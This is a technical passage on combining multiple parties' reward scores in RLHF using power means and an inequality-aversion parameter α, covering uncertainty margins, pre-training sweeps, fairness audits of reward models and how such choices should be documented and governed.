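Subtracting a margin for uncertainty protects only against overrated responses. If the minority's reward model underrated Response D and the score was uncertain, the margin would lower that score even further, and only more data could correct the error.

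The effect of a margin on a party's weight also depends on α. Suppose a party's estimated score is 0.50 and its margin is 0.25. Subtracting the margin halves the score, which doubles the party's marginal weight relative to the others at α = 1 and quadruples it at α = 2. Because fewer comparisons mean a wider margin, a party could gain influence by supplying fewer. In their guarantee, Zhong and colleagues set Γ for everyone based on the party with the fewest comparisons. This avoids directly rewarding a party for supplying fewer comparisons, but it gives parties with plenty of data wider margins than they need.

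Subtracting a full margin for every party is also too cautious when α is low. If five parties' scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, subtracting two standard deviations from each score lowers the arithmetic mean by 0.2. But the standard deviation of the mean is only 0.045, so a margin of 0.09 would be enough. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for replacing each single reward value with a probability distribution, which suggests an alternative. A developer could draw many plausible sets of scores, calculate the power mean of each set, and train on, say, the tenth percentile of the results. The developer could then adjust caution through the percentile and inequality aversion through α.

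Every such margin depends on the model of uncertainty behind it. Zhong and colleagues' margins cover the error from having too few comparisons, assuming the features are the right ones. If all the parties' reward models start from the same pretrained language model and inherit its bias toward long answers, more comparisons will shrink the margins whether or not they correct that bias.

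## Testing the choice before and after training

Changing α may not affect which responses a developer selects, while changing the zero point can affect the selection a lot. The developer can check for both effects before training by calculating which responses they would select from a fixed set under each α and zero point.

### Sweeping α before training

1. Collect a few hundred realistic prompts, draw perhaps 16 responses to each, and score every response for every party.
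2. Calculate the power mean of each response's scores at closely spaced values of α, and record the winner at each value.
3. Note the thresholds where the winner changes, and count the prompts on which any two disputed values of α select different responses.
4. Repeat the sweep with every scale and zero point that someone on the project would defend.

In the five-person example, Response A wins when α is below about 0.53, B wins from there to about 8.0, and C wins above that. A team divided between α = 1 and α = 3 would get B either way, so it has nothing to settle for this prompt, but a team divided between 0.4 and 0.6 does, because 0.4 selects A and 0.6 selects B.

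Checking many values of α is safer than searching for a single threshold, because the ranking of two responses can reverse more than once as α increases. Suppose three people score one response 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2, and another 0.5, 0.5 and 0.19. The first response ranks higher at α = 0, the second at α = 1, and the first again above about α = 14.5.

The sweep also shows how much the team could lose by choosing the wrong α. B's power mean is at least 80% of the best available at every α, compared with at least 68% for C and 20% for A. If the team can't agree on α, B is the safest of the three.

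The next table repeats the sweep with other scales and zero points.

| Scores | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Below 0.53 | 0.53 to 8.0 | Above 8.0 |
| 0.05 subtracted from every score | Below 0.45 | 0.45 to 7.2 | Above 7.2 |
| 1 added to every score | Below 1.80 | 1.80 to 24 | Above 24 |
| Minority member's scores doubled | Ties with B at 0 | Above 0 | Never |
| Each person's scores stretched to run from 0 to 1 | Below 0.48 | Above 0.48 | Never |

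Subtracting 0.05 hardly matters. Adding 1 makes the choice between α = 1 and α = 3 matter, because A now wins at α = 1 and B wins at α = 3. If both zero points are defensible, the team should choose between them before it discusses α.

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, did a similar sweep over whole policies. Like Shapira and colleagues, they build a small set of policies, in this case with a nearly optimal one for every α. Their method starts at a high α, finds the best policy there, and lowers α until that policy might fall too far short of the best. It then adds the best policy at the new α and continues. With $n$ parties and a required fraction $f$ of the best possible power mean, the starting value is

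$$\alpha = 1+\frac{\log n}{\log(1/f)},$$

because the best policy at this α is also good enough at every higher one. For five parties and $f$ = 0.9, a sweep can stop at about 16.

They tested it on three problems, each with a fixed set of already trained policies. In scheduling health workers' calls for ARMMAN, a single policy achieved at least 92% of the best possible power mean at every α. In a simulated taxi service, one policy guaranteed only 66%, and it took ten policies to guarantee 99%. None of the policies were language models, but the results suggest that a developer may need only a few training runs to see the main options.

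The zero point affects this test too. Kim and colleagues prove a limit on the number of policies needed, which grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest possible rewards. If rewards run from 0.01 to 1, that logarithm is 4.6. Adding 1 to every reward cuts it to 0.7. The shift alone makes the choice of α look less important.

### Watching the separate scores

During training, the developer should plot each separate score as well as the combined one. In Yuan and colleagues' maths experiment, a plot of the summed reward alone would have hidden the fall in accuracy. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a tool for training language models, logs the mean and standard deviation of each reward function as well as the weighted total. It also logs how often all the responses to a prompt receive the same reward, in which case GRPO learns nothing from them. Because the trainer's total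 is a weighted sum, a developer who wants a power mean has to supply it as a single reward function. The developer can keep the separate scores in the log by including them with a weight of zero.

Plotting each party's share of the total marginal weight is also useful. At Response A, the minority member has 69% of the weight at α = 1 and more than 99% at α = 3. If one party's share stays close to 100%, the other parties have almost no influence on training.

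### Asking the people concerned

After training, high scores from the reward models are weak evidence of success, because training selected for them. The developer should ask people from each party to compare the old and new models' answers to prompts like their own, without telling them which model wrote which answer. The results should include the overall mean, the mean for the worst-off group, and the spread across individuals.

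The estimate of the worst-off group's satisfaction is biased if the developer uses the same data to identify the group and to measure its satisfaction. If ten groups are equally satisfied and each group's average has a standard error of 0.05, the lowest average will be about 0.08 too low. Using half of the answers to identify the group and the other half to measure its satisfaction removes this bias.

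Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show why the spread matters. They fitted a model of preferences to each of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses, then predicted how well each person would do under several ways of combining those preferences. They predicted that some people would do worse under ordinary RLHF than if a coin had picked between the two responses, and some even under a policy that maximised average welfare. These predictions can't replace asking people, but they can help a developer decide whom to ask.

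### Inequality audits of reward models

An audit can also test the reward model itself, by measuring how accurately it predicts each user's choices and then applying economists' measures of income inequality to those accuracies. *From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues, 2025) uses three standard measures. The Gini coefficient is the average gap in accuracy between two users, divided by twice the mean accuracy. The Kuznets ratio compares the total accuracy for the best-served fifth of users with that for the worst-served fifth. The paper mostly calculates the third measure, the Atkinson index, at infinite α, where it depends only on the minimum and mean accuracy.

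The researchers first examined PickScore, a reward model for AI-generated images. Among users who were in its training data, its average accuracy was 60% and its Gini coefficient was 0.14, but its Atkinson index was 1, meaning it got every test comparison wrong for at least one person. Chance explains some of this, because a model that is right 60% of the time gets both comparisons wrong for 16% of people who made only two. When the researchers kept only users with more than 20 test comparisons, the Gini coefficient fell to 0.08, but the Atkinson index was still 0.95. With an average accuracy of 65%, this implies that the model was right only about 3% of the time for the worst-served person, who has little effect on the Gini coefficient when there are many users.

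An audit at infinite α therefore searches for the worst case, so a single bad estimate can determine the result. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) uses α = 0.5 instead, because some users' scores are zero and the formula breaks down at higher values of α. It also describes a version for groups, which takes a power mean within each group before comparing the groups, so that a group's average can't hide its worst-off members.

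### When everyone is served equally badly

All of these measures are relative. If five people all score a response 0.10, its Atkinson index is 0 at every α. Response B has an index of almost 3% at α = 1, although everyone scores it at least 0.40. A rule that only limited the index to 2% would reject B and accept the response that everyone scored 0.10.

Gowaikar and colleagues found something close to this when they trained models to predict how 22 people in Montreal compared photographs of public spaces. The Gini coefficients were only about 0.01, but average accuracies were 50% to 52%, about what guessing between two photographs would achieve. Inequality also tended to be higher on the criteria the models predicted best.

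Their experiment with ratings of jokes has a further complication, because it applied the formulas to each user's prediction error. Errors are low for people who are served well, so at infinite α the Atkinson index depends on the *best*-served user. One way of rescaling the ratings, called Mehestan scaling, cut the Gini coefficient from 0.14 to 0.10 and the Atkinson index from 0.96 to 0.67, compared with ordinary standardisation. Meanwhile the average error rose from 0.27 to 0.89, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served users grew from 0.76 to 2.19. The published figures imply that the best-served user's error rose from about 0.01 to 0.29, which is why the index improved. (Mehestan scaling may also have spread the ratings out, which would raise the errors even if the predictions were no worse.)

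The choice of zero point also matters for accuracy. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard reward model on users with five types of preference, three of them rare. Its accuracy was 79% for the majority types and 31% for the rare ones, which made up 15% of users. For those users, the model usually preferred the response they had rejected. Yet the Gini coefficient was only 0.14, and the Atkinson index of the two group averages, weighted by size, is 4% at α = 1. Both measures treat 0% accuracy as zero, but a coin toss achieves 50%. If accuracy is measured from 50% instead, the score for the rare types is negative and the Atkinson index is undefined.

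Zhao and colleagues recommend reading inequality and accuracy together. In their tests, giving minority users more weight in training raised accuracy for the rare types to 73% but lowered it to 76% for the majority. Their own method trains a specialist model for each group and then trains a single model to reproduce the specialists' judgements. It reached 74% for the rare types and kept the majority at 79%. The two methods' Gini coefficients were almost the same, 0.076 and 0.073, so they hardly reflect the majority's loss of accuracy under the first method.

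A policy can be unfair even if the reward model predicts everyone equally well. If the developer takes the arithmetic mean of perfectly accurate scores, the minority member in the five-person example still gets Response A.

### From symptoms to causes

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| The combined score rises while one score falls | An easy quality is making up for a hard one, or α is too low | Whether the scores should count as equals, then α |
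| Answers become bland, and nobody likes or dislikes them much | α is high and applied to each response, or the system can't tell users apart | Where the average is applied, and whether the system could ask |
| One party decides almost every case | Its scores are close to zero, its reward model is too pessimistic, or α is very high | The zero point and that party's data, then α |
| Winners change when someone rescales the scores | The developer chose α without fixing the scale | The scale and zero point |
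| Changing α has no effect | A large constant in the scores, or candidates that everyone ranks alike | The zero point and the set of responses |
| The scores rise but people's ratings don't | The reward models share an error | The reward models, using new human judgements |
| Inequality is low and so is the mean | The reward models or the training are poor for everyone | The reward models and training, before α |

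When one party's scores decide every case, the developer can raise those scores by their likely error and run the sweep again. If many winners change, the developer needs more data on that party before changing α. If the winning answers are bland, the developer can check whether any candidate is one that a party rates very highly. If there are none, lowering α won't help because there is no better candidate to select.

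### What to publish

An announcement that a model "maximises Nash welfare" isn't enough for an outsider to reproduce the choice. A useful record would contain:

- what each score measures, whose it is, and how many comparisons lie behind it
- the scale, the zero point, and how the developer fixed them
- the full formula, with α, the weight of each party, and any margin for uncertainty
- whether the formula applies to each response or to averages over the policy
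- the evidence for α, including the range of values that judges' answers supported
- the thresholds from the sweep under each scale
- the mean, the worst-off group's result and the spread, as measured by asking people
- who made the decision, whom they consulted, and what result would make them reconsider

This would fit into a Reward Report, a document that developers keep updating with what a system optimises, the assumptions behind that choice, and later changes to either. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes the format and argues that documents describing a model at one moment leave out why its designers expected an objective to work and what evidence would prove them wrong. Updates matter for α because a new version of the reward models can move every threshold while the published α stays the same.

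European law already requires part of this record. The AI Act's *Annex XI* requires providers of general-purpose models to document their key design choices, the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". It doesn't mention inequality aversion, but it plausibly covers a parameter that determines how a model trades one group's preferences against another's. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but they have to publish only a summary of their training content. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Annex IV* text also requires accuracy figures for specific groups of people, though The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties until at least December 2027.

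### Who should set α

By default, developers set α, and training on pooled comparisons doesn't avoid the choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a model trained this way behaves on average as if it answered each query by picking a labeller at random and copying that person's choice. So whoever recruits the labellers has already decided how much each group counts. The researchers warn that explicit parameters also "concentrate power in whoever sets them", but don't settle who should set them. A developer knows the scores best but has a commercial reason to favour its largest group of customers.

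The people affected have a better claim to decide how their interests trade off. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, study a way to include them when dividing goods. Each person reports how much they value the goods and how much they dislike being worse off or better off than others, and the designer maximises the sum of these broader preferences. The proportion of total utility lost, compared with maximising ordinary utility, grows at most linearly with people's aversion to inequality, regardless of the number of participants. However, one individual's loss can grow with that number.

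A simple vote on α would work badly once people have seen the sweep. In the five-person example, people would vote four to one for an α below 0.53, and the minority would lose its protection. It is better to fit α to impartial judgements, as described earlier, and to collect those judgements before publishing the thresholds.

A regulator could overrule both, but requiring a particular α would achieve little. A developer told to use α = 2 could add 2 to every score and still select Response A. Regulators would do better to require the record, check it, and set standards for results. Wojtowicz and colleagues test one such standard, a welfare floor, by maximising average welfare on condition that nobody falls below a set level. In their data, raising the floor lowered the average, and most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people. A regulator would still have to decide how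 much everyone else should give up for them, as it would when choosing α, but it could describe that trade-off in terms of what happens to people.
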